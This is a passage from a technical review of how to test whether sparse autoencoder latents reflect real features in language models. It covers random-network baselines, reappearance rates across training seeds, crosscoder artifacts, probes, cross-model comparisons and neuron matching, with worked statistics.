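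### Scores that separate learned from random

A better test would measure something that depends on the network's learned weights. In *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of SAEs on the input and output of an MLP, the part of a layer that processes each token separately. They added a loss penalty that encourages each output latent to depend on only a few input latents. They measured this dependence with the Jacobian, a table of how much each output latent changes when each input latent changes slightly. With 32 latents active on each side, at most 1,024 entries per token can be nonzero.

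The connections were much sparser in trained Pythia models than in re-randomised ones. Comparing sparsity is a more promising test than comparing average interpretability because the connections depend on what the MLP computes. Farnik and colleagues call the finding preliminary, and it concerns whole dictionaries, so it doesn't show that any single latent is a real feature.

The next table sets out how well each score has discriminated so far. A dash means that none of these studies made the comparison.

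| Score | Trained against random network | Learned against random SAE parts |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | Often poor | Good against fully frozen parts, weaker against a soft-frozen decoder |
| Average automated interpretability | Poor in larger models | Good against a frozen encoder, poor against a soft-frozen decoder |
| Interpretability together with token entropy | Good for some latents | – |
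| Probing with one latent | – | Poor against a frozen decoder |
| Causal editing | – | Good against a frozen decoder on one layer, poor against a soft-frozen one |
| Sparsity of the Jacobian | Good | – |

A single latent should be compared with random-network latents of the same kind. The "recipes" latent fires on many different words, so comparing its interpretability score with that of a latent for the word "papers" would be misleading. A researcher should train an SAE of the same design on a randomised copy of the network, choose latents whose firing is spread over a similar number of tokens, and score them all on several samples of text. If "recipes" scores well above nearly all of them, the latent probably reflects something the network learned, though the score can't show whether later layers use it.

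## Retraining with new random seeds

A latent can score well above latents from a random network even if its direction comes from the SAE's random starting weights. The simplest check is to retrain the SAE with new seeds and see whether the latent reappears.

### The procedure

1. Retrain the SAE several times on the same activations, in the same order and with the same settings, using a new seed each time.
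2. Find the latent's counterpart in each new SAE. This can be its nearest neighbour, the latent with the most similar direction, or its partner in the best one-to-one pairing of the two dictionaries.
3. Count the counterpart as a match if the cosine similarity reaches a threshold, usually 0.7.
4. Divide the number of SAEs that contain a match by the number of retrained SAEs. The result is the latent's reappearance rate.

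The choice between nearest neighbours and one-to-one pairing makes little difference in practice. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that the two methods matched almost exactly the same latents.

The threshold matters more. Among 16,384 random directions in 768 dimensions, the one nearest to a given latent typically has a similarity of only about 0.14, so a match at 0.7 will almost never occur by chance. But a threshold of 0.7 also accepts directions almost 46 degrees apart, including the merged latent in the absorption example.

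Suppose a researcher retrains the SAE that produced the "recipes" latent 20 times. The nearest latent has a similarity between 0.82 and 0.93 in 14 of the new SAEs, 0.74 in one, and between 0.3 and 0.6 in the other five. Fifteen SAEs contain a match, so the reappearance rate is 0.75. For a rate r from N retrained SAEs, the standard error is √(r(1 − r)/N), which here is about 0.10, and a 95% confidence interval runs from 0.53 to 0.89. A threshold of 0.8 would lower the rate to 0.70. The five SAEs without a match are also worth inspecting, because some may have split recipes into separate latents for baking and for cooking meat, while others may have nothing similar.

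A few retrainings give little information about a single latent. A latent with a true return rate of 0.75 has a 56% chance of returning in both of two new SAEs. If it returns in neither, any return rate up to about 0.78 is still compatible with that result at 95% confidence. Even if a latent returns every time, it takes 59 retrainings to rule out a return rate below 0.95 with 95% confidence.

### The first large mismatch

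Paulo and Belrose (2025) made the problem widely known in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They paired the latents of two SAEs once by their encoder patterns and once by their decoder directions. Under their strict rule, a latent counted as shared only if both pairings gave it the same partner with a similarity of at least 0.7. Only 30% of the latents were shared between two SAEs with 131,000 latents each, trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B. The figure was 42% for two SAEs with 32,768 latents, trained on an MLP in Pythia-160M.

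They then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia-160M. The share of latents found in only one SAE fell from 58% with two SAEs to about 35% with nine. The decline was slow, and a curve that levelled off above zero fitted it better than one that fell to zero. This suggests that some latents would still appear in only one SAE however many more were trained, although nine is a small number to extrapolate from.

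The unmatched latents were often easy to interpret. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.87 on detection. Its assigned partner in the other SAE fired on fragments of words, and the two had a similarity of 0.10. On average, though, latents shared by more SAEs had better explanations. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an SAE gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition of activation space" rather than a complete list of the features a model uses.

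### Ninety-six dictionaries

Gerasimov and colleagues trained enough SAEs to estimate a match rate for every latent. Their main experiment used 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents and k = 64, each trained on a billion activations from the middle of GPT-2. They picked one SAE as the anchor and searched the other 95 for matches to each of its latents. They called a latent stable if its match rate was at least 0.95 (91 or more SAEs) and unstable if it was at most 0.05 (four or fewer).

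The average rate was about 0.75, but few latents were near it. About 52% were stable, about 10% were unstable, and most of the rest were closer to stable than unstable. The average therefore obscures the difference between the stable and unstable groups. In a separate comparison of several models, the same layer and dictionary size gave 45% stable and 8% unstable.

Stable latents fired on 0.44% of tokens on average and unstable ones on 0.18%. Among latents with good explanations, the word "substring" appeared in 39% of explanations for unstable latents and 11% for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% for unstable latents and 32% for stable ones. A typical stable latent fired on "no longer" and similar negations. One unstable latent fired on words starting with "wa", "por", "po" or similar letters, which looks like an arbitrary part of the vocabulary. In a test on 100 explanations, GPT-5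 could tell stable from unstable latents with 88% accuracy from the explanations alone.

To see how much stable and unstable latents contributed, Gerasimov and colleagues set some of each to zero and measured the effect. Unstable latents fire less often, so the researchers removed four of them for every stable one. Based on average firing rates, the unstable set should have accounted for about 1.6 times as many firings as the stable set. Yet removing it barely changed the explained variance, and the network's predictions got only slightly worse when it ran on the reconstruction. Removing the stable set worsened both measures much more. These results are averages over ordinary text, so an unstable latent could still matter a great deal on the few inputs where it fires.

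The last part of the study was a null control, in which SAEs were trained in the same way on a GPT-2 with random weights. Across a wide range of thresholds, hardly any of their latents were stable, yet many still got high interpretability scores. Reappearance rates therefore distinguished the trained network from the random one, which automated interpretability would not have done reliably. The low stability is a little surprising, because a random network preserves the identity of the input word, so one might expect latents for single words to return every time. The result is good evidence that stability across a whole dictionary depends on what the network learned, but weaker evidence about any one latent, which could still track a regularity of the text.

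### More training data

Disagreement between seeds is partly a sign of unfinished training, and more data reduces it. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) trained three TopK SAEs with k = 64 on Pythia-70m. They called a latent stable if it had a match in both of the other SAEs and unstable if it had a match in neither, and left out the rest. Among the latents they classified, the stable share rose from 15% after 50 million tokens to 76% after a billion.

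Ghosh and colleagues studied smaller amounts of training data, comparing SAEs for Gemma 2 2B with a reference SAE trained on 500 million activations. In the table, "same partner" means that pairing by encoder and pairing by decoder gave the same latent in the reference SAE, however weak the similarity. "Strict match" also requires both similarities to exceed 0.7.

| Training data | BatchTopK, same partner | BatchTopK, strict match | ReLU, same partner | ReLU, strict match |
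|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% | 76.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% | 83.1% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% | 85.3% | 47.3% |

Reconstruction was already close to the reference at 25 to 50 million activations, when most latents still had no strict match. Someone who stops training once the reconstruction error levels off will therefore probably stop too early to trust individual latents.

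This is not a pure test of seeds, because both SAEs seem to have started from the same random weights. Ghosh and colleagues print three matched pairs as examples, and in two of them the latent has the same index number in both SAEs, which would be very unlikely among so many latents if the starting weights differed. If the SAEs did start from the same weights, SAEs with different starting weights would probably agree even less, and some of the loose agreement at 5 million may come from latents that had not yet moved far from where they started.

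More data does not seem to eliminate the disagreement. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on 10 million to 10 billion tokens. The unstable share fell at first and then levelled off at about 8%, while the stable share kept rising slowly. Under Ghosh and colleagues' theorem, such a plateau points to incomplete optimisation or a lack of identifiability.

### Why the headline figures differ

Published figures for how well features reproduce across seeds range from under 2% to over 90%, partly because studies count different things. For the 96 SAEs of Gerasimov and colleagues, the figure could be 75% (the average match between two SAEs), 52% (latents that nearly always return) or 90% (latents that return at least occasionally). Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, report the MCC rather than a share, and compute it between two learned dictionaries, not against planted features.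 Their TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M scored about 0.80.

Dictionary size also affects how many latents match between seeds. On one embedding model, Peng and colleagues matched 92% of latents between two seeds when the dictionary had 512 latents, 87% when it had 4,096 and 55% when it had 32,768. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) describes an extreme case, an SAE with only 15 latents, trained on whole sentences, for which 93% of latents matched between runs.

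| Study | Network | Latents | What counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* | A 7-billion-parameter reasoning model | 15 | One-to-one match between two runs | 93% |
| Peng and colleagues | Embedding model | 4,096 | Match between two runs | 87% |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-70m | 8,192 | Nearest neighbour in both other runs | 64% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | 16,384 | Nearest neighbour in at least 95% of 95 runs | 52% |
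| Song and colleagues | Pythia-160M | 16,384 | Average similarity of pairs | 0.80 |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M | 32,768 | Encoder and decoder match between two runs | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | 131,000 | Encoder and decoder match between two runs | 30% |

The effect of dictionary size is less consistent than it appears in the table. For the GPT-2 layer in their main experiment, Gerasimov and colleagues found almost no change in the stable share between 16,384 and 65,536 latents. For the corresponding layer of Pythia-160M, the stable share rose from 51% to 57% and then fell to 32%. The layer can matter more than the dictionary size. With 16,384 latents, 22% were unstable at layer 4 of GPT-2, compared with 3% at layer 10.

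The number of active latents has a clearer effect. In TopK SAEs, raising k from 32 to 80 reduced the share of stable latents from 62% to 50% on GPT-2. Lim and colleagues saw it fall from 64% at k = 64 to 56% at k = 128 and 3% at k = 256. At k = 256 most latents never fired, but only about 16% of those that did were stable.

Two studies of the same layer of the same model found very different figures. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, also trained TopK SAEs on layer 3 of Pythia-70m. In their ordinary SAEs, under 2% of latents were strictly shared across three seeds, and under 10% had a match by direction alone. Their dictionaries were twice as large as those of Lim and colleagues, but that hardly seems enough to explain a gap between 10% and 64%. Different amounts of training could account for much of it.

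The studies also disagree about which design is most stable. Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs with an L1 penalty agree across seeds more than TopK SAEs do, and so did Gerasimov and colleagues. Song and colleagues found the opposite. One likely reason is that they average over the entire dictionary, and their L1 SAEs had many latents that rarely fired and matched badly. They also tuned each design for the highest agreement. The ranking is not settled because nobody has compared the designs using both scores on the same SAEs.

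### Matching by direction, firing and effect

All these rates compare the directions of latents, but latents can also be compared by when they fire and by how deleting them changes the network's output. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) proved that latents with similar directions need not fire on similar inputs, even when both SAEs reconstruct the activations exactly. For example, each of two SAEs could split a feature into two latents with the same direction, one for questions and one for statements. The question latent in the first SAE and the statement latent in the second would have a directional similarity of 1 but never fire together. Conversely, if two features always occur together, a latent for one fires on exactly the same inputs as a latent for the other, even if their directions are perpendicular.

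Latents that match in direction across seeds usually also fire on similar inputs. For the stable latents in Lim and colleagues' study, a latent's firing typically had a correlation of 0.90 with its match's firing and at most 0.03 with that of the second-nearest latent.

Agreement about effects is weaker. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, studied two vision encoders, networks that turn images into vectors. Li deleted a latent's contribution, separately deleted its partner's contribution in an SAE trained with another seed, and compared the resulting changes in the network's output. A pair passed if the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the first change. Across three combinations of network, layer and dictionary size, 12%, 41% and 70% of all pairs passed. No pair passed when the second SAE had random directions.

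Those figures include pairs with little similarity. Among pairs whose encoder and decoder similarities both exceeded 0.7, the pass rates were 59%, 79% and 89%. A match by this usual standard is therefore a fair guide to whether two features have the same effect, though 11% to 41% of matched pairs failed the test.

A formula in Li's study shows why. Before any later layer has acted, the squared difference between two latents' contributions, as a share of the first one's squared size, is

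1 + r² − 2rcρ

where c is the cosine similarity of the directions, ρ is the cosine similarity of the firing strengths across inputs, and r is the ratio of the overall strengths. If two latents fire identically but their directions have a similarity of 0.7, the result is 1 + 1 − 1.4, or 0.6. Even a pair with 0.9 on both measures differs by 0.38, which is above the limit of 0.25 that corresponds to Li's standard. Li found that applying this limit to the contributions predicted the outcome of the full test for all but 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting. A researcher with two matched latents can therefore multiply three numbers together and learn much more than the direction alone reveals.

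### Real structure behind unstable latents

It is tempting to infer that a latent which doesn't return was never real. There are several ways for this to be wrong.

A real feature may be missing from an SAE because the dictionary is too small to hold every feature. Suppose a network has 30,000 equally useful features and each SAE has room for 16,000. If the seed determines which features get a latent, each feature will appear in about 53% of SAEs, even though every latent represents a real feature. This could be why the citation latent of Paulo and Belrose was missing from their other SAE.

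The objective may also leave the choice of axes open within part of the space, as in the circle with no preferred axes. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this idea by planting 100 features in 32 dimensions and training TopK SAEs with several seeds. Eighty features had directions spread over the whole space, and the other 20 lay in a single plane. Eight features were active at a time, all with the same strength.

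Latents for the 80 spread-out features reappeared almost every time and pointed in nearly the right directions. Latents for the 20 features in the plane had a reappearance rate of about 0.25 and matched the planted directions poorly. But Gerasimov and colleagues found that the spaces spanned by these latents were much more similar across SAEs than chance would predict. The individual latents were unreliable guides to the 20 features, even though both the features and the plane were real.

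Rotation within the plane can't fully explain such a low rate. With a threshold of 0.7, four evenly spaced latents in a plane are enough to match every direction in it. The retrained SAEs must therefore have had fewer latents there, unevenly spaced ones, or latents that combined the plane with other directions. The experiment still shows that real features can be unstable.

The data still contained information about the 20 planted directions. Gerasimov and colleagues took the inputs on which exactly one unstable latent fired, added that latent's direction to the part of each input the SAE had failed to reconstruct, and grouped the results into 20 clusters. The cluster centres were much closer to the planted directions than the latents had been. The researchers had to know that there were 20 directions, so this isn't yet a method for real networks.

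The evidence for a shared subspace in GPT-2 is suggestive. The unstable latents spread over the equivalent of about 450 to 500 of the 768 dimensions, compared with about 620 for an equal number of stable ones. The main dimensions of one SAE's unstable latents also described the unstable latents of other SAEs well. But a subspace of 450 dimensions is large, so knowing that a latent lies in it gives little information about what the latent represents. Gerasimov and colleagues note that their results don't prove that every unstable latent arises in this way.

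The findings about labels fit this idea, though. Suppose GPT-2 encodes the spelling of word fragments in one part of its activation space. Each SAE could then group the fragments differently, with one putting "wa" with "por" and another putting "wa" with "wi". The spelling information would be real even though the groups were artifacts. Someone who finds an unstable latent should therefore examine the space it shares with similar latents before concluding that it reflects nothing real in the model. The individual latent is still a poor basis for an explanation.

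Researchers may be able to tell which latents are likely to be unstable without training dozens of SAEs. Lim and colleagues predicted stability from six measurements on a single SAE. Given one stable and one unstable latent, the prediction ranked them correctly 87% of the time, compared with 61% for firing frequency alone. The best single measurement was the average similarity between a latent and its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Crowded latents returned more often than isolated ones, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. Chance matches are unlikely to explain this, because no latent had a match at 0.7 when they rotated the other dictionary at random, which preserves the crowding.

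### Reliability and validity

Psychologists distinguish between a measurement's reliability (whether repeating it gives the same answer) and its validity (whether the answer is right). A bathroom scale that always reads two kilograms too high is reliable but not valid. Reappearance rates measure reliability, and the question is how well they indicate validity.

Song and colleagues make the best case that they can. They argue that researchers should routinely report agreement between runs, and they tested on planted features whether it tracks the truth. In the first test, they put 16 features in eight dimensions with three active at a time, and gave the SAEs exactly 16 latents. TopK SAEs had an MCC of 0.97 with the planted features, and agreement between runs was about as high. SAEs with an L1 penalty had an MCC of 0.63, and again agreement between runs was similar. (By a rough calculation,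 random directions would also score about 0.6 in so small a space, so the L1 SAEs may have learned almost nothing.)

They then made the dictionary the wrong size.

| Planted features | Latents | MCC with planted features | MCC between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 160 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| 800 | 80 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

In both cases agreement between runs was lower than recovery, and Song and colleagues treat agreement as a practical lower bound on recovery. They attribute the gap in the first row to each feature having several good latents that an SAE could learn. The gap could also come from surplus latents. With 80 features and 160 latents, the MCC with the planted features averages over only the 80 best pairs, while the MCC between runs covers all 160 latents. If the 80 surplus latents had no features left to learn, they would match badly between runs and lower the average. In that case the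 lower score would correctly indicate that the surplus latents are artifacts.

The "lower bound" also depends on the test conditions. The planted features in these experiments were not nested, and the TopK SAEs had the right value of k, so nothing pushed every SAE towards the same mistake. With nested features, absorption can recur in every run, so both latents in the earlier parent-and-child example could have a reappearance rate of 1 despite their errors. Setting L0 too low also distorts latents whatever the starting weights, so retraining does not guard against that error either.

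Suppose a real feature's latent returns in 80% of retrained SAEs. If an artifact of the random start returns in 5%, one reappearance multiplies the odds that the latent is a real feature by 16, and further reappearances raise them more. If the artifact instead comes from the training objective and returns in 90%, a reappearance slightly lowers the odds, and a hundred retrainings won't help. Mesosomes kept reappearing in electron micrographs for a similar reason, because the chemical fixation used to prepare the bacteria produced them.

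Gerasimov and colleagues compared SAE designs on GPT-2, and their results for dictionaries of 16,384 latents show that stability guarantees little. A HierarchicalTopK SAE has one dictionary trained to work at several values of k.

| SAE | L0 | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 91 | 0.856 | 76.4% | 0.6% |
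| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The ReLU SAEs are by far the most stable, and at a similar L0 they reconstruct the activations worst. Their lower explained variance doesn't fully account for their stability, since the ReLU SAE with an L0 of 91 reconstructs about as well as the TopK SAE with an L0 of 32 and is still more stable. The L1 penalty itself probably makes the runs agree. But stability alone isn't a good reason to choose ReLU SAEs, because the penalty also causes shrinkage and favours absorption, and SAEs trained with it did badly on planted features in tests by Plascencia and by Song and colleagues.

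Stability is also easy to raise without finding anything new. Jedryszek and Crook added a small penalty on the size of the SAE's weights, and the strictly shared portion of live latents rose from under 2% to about 35%. But with k = 40, the number of live latents fell from 16,384 to 1,699, so the number of shared latents rose only from at most about 330 to roughly 600. The surviving latents may be better than average. Adding a surviving latent's direction to the network's activations changed the text in the expected way 13% of the time, compared with 6% for ordinary latents. That comparison excludes 115 of the 300 surviving latents they sampled, because the pipeline produced no valid explanation for them. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that training a smaller SAE would have much the same effect.

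Archetypal SAEs show more clearly that agreement between runs can be misleading. They build every direction from a fixed set of reference points, usually the centres of clusters in the activations, so that separate runs will agree. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) attributes their stability to how they are initialised and how the metric is designed. Shared conditions that researchers didn't plan or notice can also mislead them. Paulo and Belrose learned from the Gemma Scope team that every SAE in that collection started from the same seed, so matches between its SAEs for neighbouring layers are weaker evidence than they seem.

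Stable latents can also reconstruct well. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents of many SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and started a new SAE from the 16,384 latents with the highest reappearance rates. After brief further training, it explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary TopK SAE and did about as well on SAEBench. After the same brief training, an SAE started from the least stable latents did worse than one started from random weights. However, some of the stable latents drifted towards less stable directions as training continued, which suggests that those directions improve the training objective.

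Neither pooling nor the usual way of retraining corrects an error that all the original SAEs share, because Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues all kept the text and its order fixed. That is the right way to isolate the effect of the seed, but Lim and colleagues point out that it probably makes latents easier to match. If a latent has already reappeared under many seeds, the next retraining should use different text, a higher L0 or another SAE design.

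## Checks by independent methods and by intervention

If every run of an SAE makes the same error, retraining with new seeds can't expose it, but a different method that doesn't make that error can. *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* (Wimsatt, 1981) describes how scientists use several methods to "triangulate" on one object or result, and traces the practice back to Aristotle.

### When agreement is informative

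Suppose two methods each give a positive result for 80% of real features and 20% of artifacts. A positive result from one method multiplies the odds that a candidate is real by 0.8/0.2, or 4. The effect of a positive result from the second method depends on how the two methods' errors are related.

| Relation between the errors | Both positive if real | Both positive if not real | Odds favouring reality |
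|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.64 | 0.04 | 16 to 1 |
| The methods act as one half the time | 0.72 | 0.12 | 6 to 1 |
| The methods always act as one | 0.80 | 0.20 | 4 to 1 |

If one candidate in ten is real to begin with, agreement between two methods raises the probability to 64% if their errors are independent, 40% if they share errors half the time, and 31% if they always do. Sharing errors half the time removes most of the benefit of a second method, because independent methods rarely give the same false positive. Even if the two act as one method only a tenth of the time, their agreement multiplies the odds by about 12 instead of 16.

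Culp, who defended robustness in the dispute over mesosomes, worried about "data-technique circles", in which scientists trust a technique because it gives the right data and trust the data because the technique works. A researcher who trusts an SAE because its latents look meaningful, and trusts the latents because an SAE found them, is reasoning in such a circle. Culp's solution is agreement between techniques that don't all interpret their raw data with the same theoretical assumptions.

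Stegenga and Menon (2017), in *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, argue that using different materials and theories isn't enough to make two methods' evidence independent. The odds multiply only if the results are probabilistically independent, meaning that once we know whether the feature is real, knowing one result doesn't help us predict the other. Without this independence, two positive results can together count against a feature being real. Suppose each of two methods detects 50% of real features, but only 10% are detected by both. Each method is also fooled by 30% of artifacts, and 20% fool both. Either positive result alone favours the feature being real by 5 to 3, but together they favour an artifact by 2 to 1. A shared assumption does no harm, however, if it is so well established that nobody has reason to doubt it.

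Scientists rarely know these probabilities. Kuorikoski and Marchionni (2016), in *Evidential Diversity and the Triangulation of Phenomena*, suggest looking at how each method produces its data and asking which errors and biases the methods could share. Independence is then a matter of degree and depends on the question. Brain scans that track blood oxygen and scans that track the currents of nerve cells are fairly independent evidence that a brain area is active. They are much less independent as evidence of what the area does, because both rely on the same assumptions about where mental functions are located. Similarly, two methods might be fairly independent evidence that a direction exists in a network, but not that "recipes" is the right label, if researchers chose the label from the same passages in both cases.

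In the philosopher Jonah Schupbach's account, a new method adds support when it rules out a rival explanation of the earlier results. This account doesn't rely on probabilistic independence. After Robert Brown saw pollen grains jiggling in water in 1827, one possible explanation was a sexual drive in the pollen. Inorganic particles turned out to jiggle too, which ruled out that explanation and supported the later one that molecules were colliding with the grains.

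Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, accepts this account for some experiments but not for most comparisons of theoretical models. If several epidemic models predict that a measure will end an outbreak, the measure's actual success can't by itself explain why the models agree. The explanation also has to assume that the models are adequate for the question, and Harris argues that the account fails when the models make incompatible assumptions about the same epidemic.

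An SAE falls between these cases. It works on real activations, as a microscope works on a real specimen, but its dictionary also reflects assumptions about what features are like. If two SAE designs make conflicting assumptions, Harris's objection partly applies to their agreement. Schupbach's idea still helps in choosing the next check, which should be the one most likely to fail if the leading rival explanation is true.

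### What the available checks share with an SAE

The table ranks five checks roughly from the most shared assumptions to the fewest. For example, a researcher who applies the same SAE design to another network changes only the network and keeps the whole method.

| Check | What it shares with the original SAE | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Another seed | Text, activations, design and objective | Starting weights |
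| Another architecture | Text, activations and a preference for few active latents | Encoder or sparsity rule |
| Supervised probe | Activations and usually the assumption that features are directions | Human labels replace the sparsity objective |
| Another network | Similar text and often the same SAE design | Weights and activations |
| Decomposition of the weights | Similar text and a preference for few active parts | It explains the weights and output instead of the activations |

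Retraining with a new seed has reproduced as few as 30% of latents in a very large dictionary and as many as 93% in a tiny one. Changing the architecture can expose errors that recur no matter how many new seeds are tried, as the following case shows.

### Latents wrongly credited to chat training

Developers usually turn a base model, which continues text, into a chat model by further training. Researchers study what this training changes with a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that reads the activations of both models on the same text. Each of its latents has a single strength but two directions, one for rebuilding each model's activations. If the base model's direction has length zero, the latent appears to be specific to the chat model.

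In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) trained a crosscoder with an L1 penalty on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. Of its latents, 3,176 seemed to be chat-only, but most of these represented something also present in the base model. The L1 penalty can make shared latents look chat-only in two ways.

One artifact is shrinkage. Suppose a feature has strength 1 in the chat model and 0.4 in the base model, and λ is 0.8. The penalty subtracts λ/2 = 0.4 from each strength, leaving 0.6 and 0. The latent now looks chat-only, although the base model has the feature at 40% of its strength in the chat model.

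The other artifact is decoupling. A crosscoder can represent a shared feature with one latent that has a direction for each model, or with two latents, one for each model. The L1 penalty adds up the lengths of the directions, so it is the same for both arrangements. Minder and colleagues found decoupled pairs of one chat-only and one base-only latent with a cosine similarity of 1.

To detect both problems, they calculated the multiple of a latent's contribution that best fit the base model's activations, and divided it by the corresponding multiple for the chat model. A ratio near 0 means the latent is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it equally. They also calculated the ratio separately for the part of the activations that the crosscoder reconstructed, where decoupling shows up, and the part it missed, where shrinkage shows up.

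They then trained a BatchTopK crosscoder, which does not penalize length and must use two of its limited active latents for a decoupled pair. Most of its chat-only latents passed the test. L1 crosscoders that another team had trained independently had errors similar to those of the first, so repeating the experiment with the same objective would have strengthened a false conclusion.

*Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) reports that architectural choices that might seem incidental affect how separable an SAE's latents are.

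### Supervised probes

A probe learns from labelled activations, so it needs no sparsity objective. To check the "recipes" latent, a researcher could label passages as recipes or other text, train a probe at the same layer, and compare its direction and predictions with the latent's. If every recipe in the sample has a numbered list, the probe and the latent may both be tracking lists.

If latents correspond to the concepts a network uses, they should help build classifiers when data are poor. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, a 2025 study by Kantamneni and colleagues, tested this with scarce data, unbalanced classes, wrong labels and a change in the kind of text. Probes built on latents did better than ordinary probes on some datasets, but adding latent-based probes to a set of ordinary ones gave no consistent improvement. This is disappointing for SAEs as tools but only weak evidence against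 any particular latent, since a probe trained on labels can detect a concept whether or not a latent tracks it.

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) found in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* that a good probe score can also be misleading. A transcoder is a relative of the SAE that predicts an MLP's output from its input through a sparse set of latents. They used transcoder latents, and separately the MLP's own neurons, to detect 1,500 two-word phrases. The neurons had a nearly perfect average AUROC of 0.988. But the passage that most strongly activated the neuron chosen for a phrase almost never contained that phrase, whereas for the chosen transcoder latent it did 75.6% of the time. The neurons must have been responding to something that was only correlated with the phrases.

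Even a perfect probe would show only that the information is available. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) note in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that language models encode some linguistic properties that their task doesn't require. Similarly, researchers can read a viewed object's category from many parts of the human visual system, but only some of those signals predict how the person will categorise it.

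### Other networks

A feature that several networks share is unlikely to come from an accident in one network's training. But latents are hard to compare between networks, because the networks' activations have different dimensions and no common axes.

*One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) first translated each language model's activations into a shared space. It then trained a single TopK SAE, with 32,768 latents and 32 active at a time, on the translated activations of four models, without labels for which model each came from. For the same input, the sets of active latents in any two models had a Jaccard overlap of 0.59 to 0.61, meaning that the shared latents made up about 60% of all those active in either model, or about 24 of each model's 32. The overlap was just as high for OLMo, which was not used to train the SAE. One latent fired on cardinal numbers in every model shown and another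 on a variety of nationality terms.

Two random sets of 32 latents would hardly ever share even one, so the overlap is far from chance. But the translation step is designed to make the models look alike, and all the models were run on the same text. The overlap makes it unlikely that the number latent is peculiar to one network, but the latent could still reflect a regularity in the text. Translating the activations of networks with random weights into the same space would be a useful null control.

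A latent's absence from another network is much weaker evidence against its being a real feature. In a 2024 review that Ronge and colleagues cite, Bereska and Gavves distinguish strong universality, in which all models converge on the same basic features, from weak universality, in which similar features appear only when the task, data and architecture are similar. If only weak universality is true, a real feature of one model may be missing from another.

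### Neurons and weights

Latents can also be compared with neurons, which belong to the network and don't depend on any researcher's sparsity objective or seed. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for transcoder latents whose encoder pattern and output direction both matched the same neuron, usually with a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7. In the late layers of the Gemma 3 models, such latents made up from 6% of the dictionary in the smallest model to 37% in the largest, and accounted for 58% to 83% of all firings.

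They also trained pairs of TopK transcoders that differed only in their seed, on one layer of Gemma 3 4B.

| Latents | Matched under another seed | Matched to a neuron | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 8,100 | 7,600 |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 14,200 | 12,600 |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 11,500 | 10,500 |

In the smallest dictionary, 78% of the latents that reappeared also matched a neuron. Making the dictionary about 30 times larger only slightly more than doubled the number of latents that reappeared.

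The neuron-matched latents also behaved more like the MLP than the other latents did. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the transcoder's Jacobian with the MLP's to test whether their outputs depend on their inputs in the same way. The similarity was about 0.3 for both the whole transcoder and the neuron-matched latents alone, but only 0.05 for all the others. In another test, many of the other latents' encoder patterns had stayed close to their random starting values, with a typical similarity of 0.48.

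Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that only the neuron-matched latents correspond stably to something in the MLP. That goes a little too far, since 11,500 latents in the largest dictionary reappeared without matching a neuron, and some of these could be real combinations of neurons. For example, when Gemma translated the Russian word for "red", three neurons with mixed meanings were active, and the transcoder combined neurons into latents specifically for red. The Jacobian also describes only small changes. Still, a latent that matches a neuron on both sides is very unlikely to be an artifact. Its label could be wrong, though, because a neuron can respond to several things.

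The training objective may not favour a dictionary with neuron-like encoder patterns over one without them, or the reverse. When Shabalin and Piotrowski started the encoder patterns at neuron directions, 92% were still similar to a neuron after training, compared with 11% when they started from random directions. Training reached the same loss from both starting points, but got there faster from neuron directions. A researcher therefore needs evidence other than the loss to choose between the two dictionaries.

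Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, decompose the weights themselves, writing each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces that each read one direction and write another. They train the pieces to add up to the original matrix, with as few as possible needed on any input. The network's output must also stay about the same when the unneeded pieces are switched off in any combination, including combinations chosen to disrupt it as much as possible.

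The last requirement discourages splitting. Suppose a network has one piece that responds to opening brackets, and a decomposition replaces it with ten copies, one for each of ten kinds of text. Supposedly only one copy is needed at a time, but training will sometimes leave the other nine on, which makes the output far too large.

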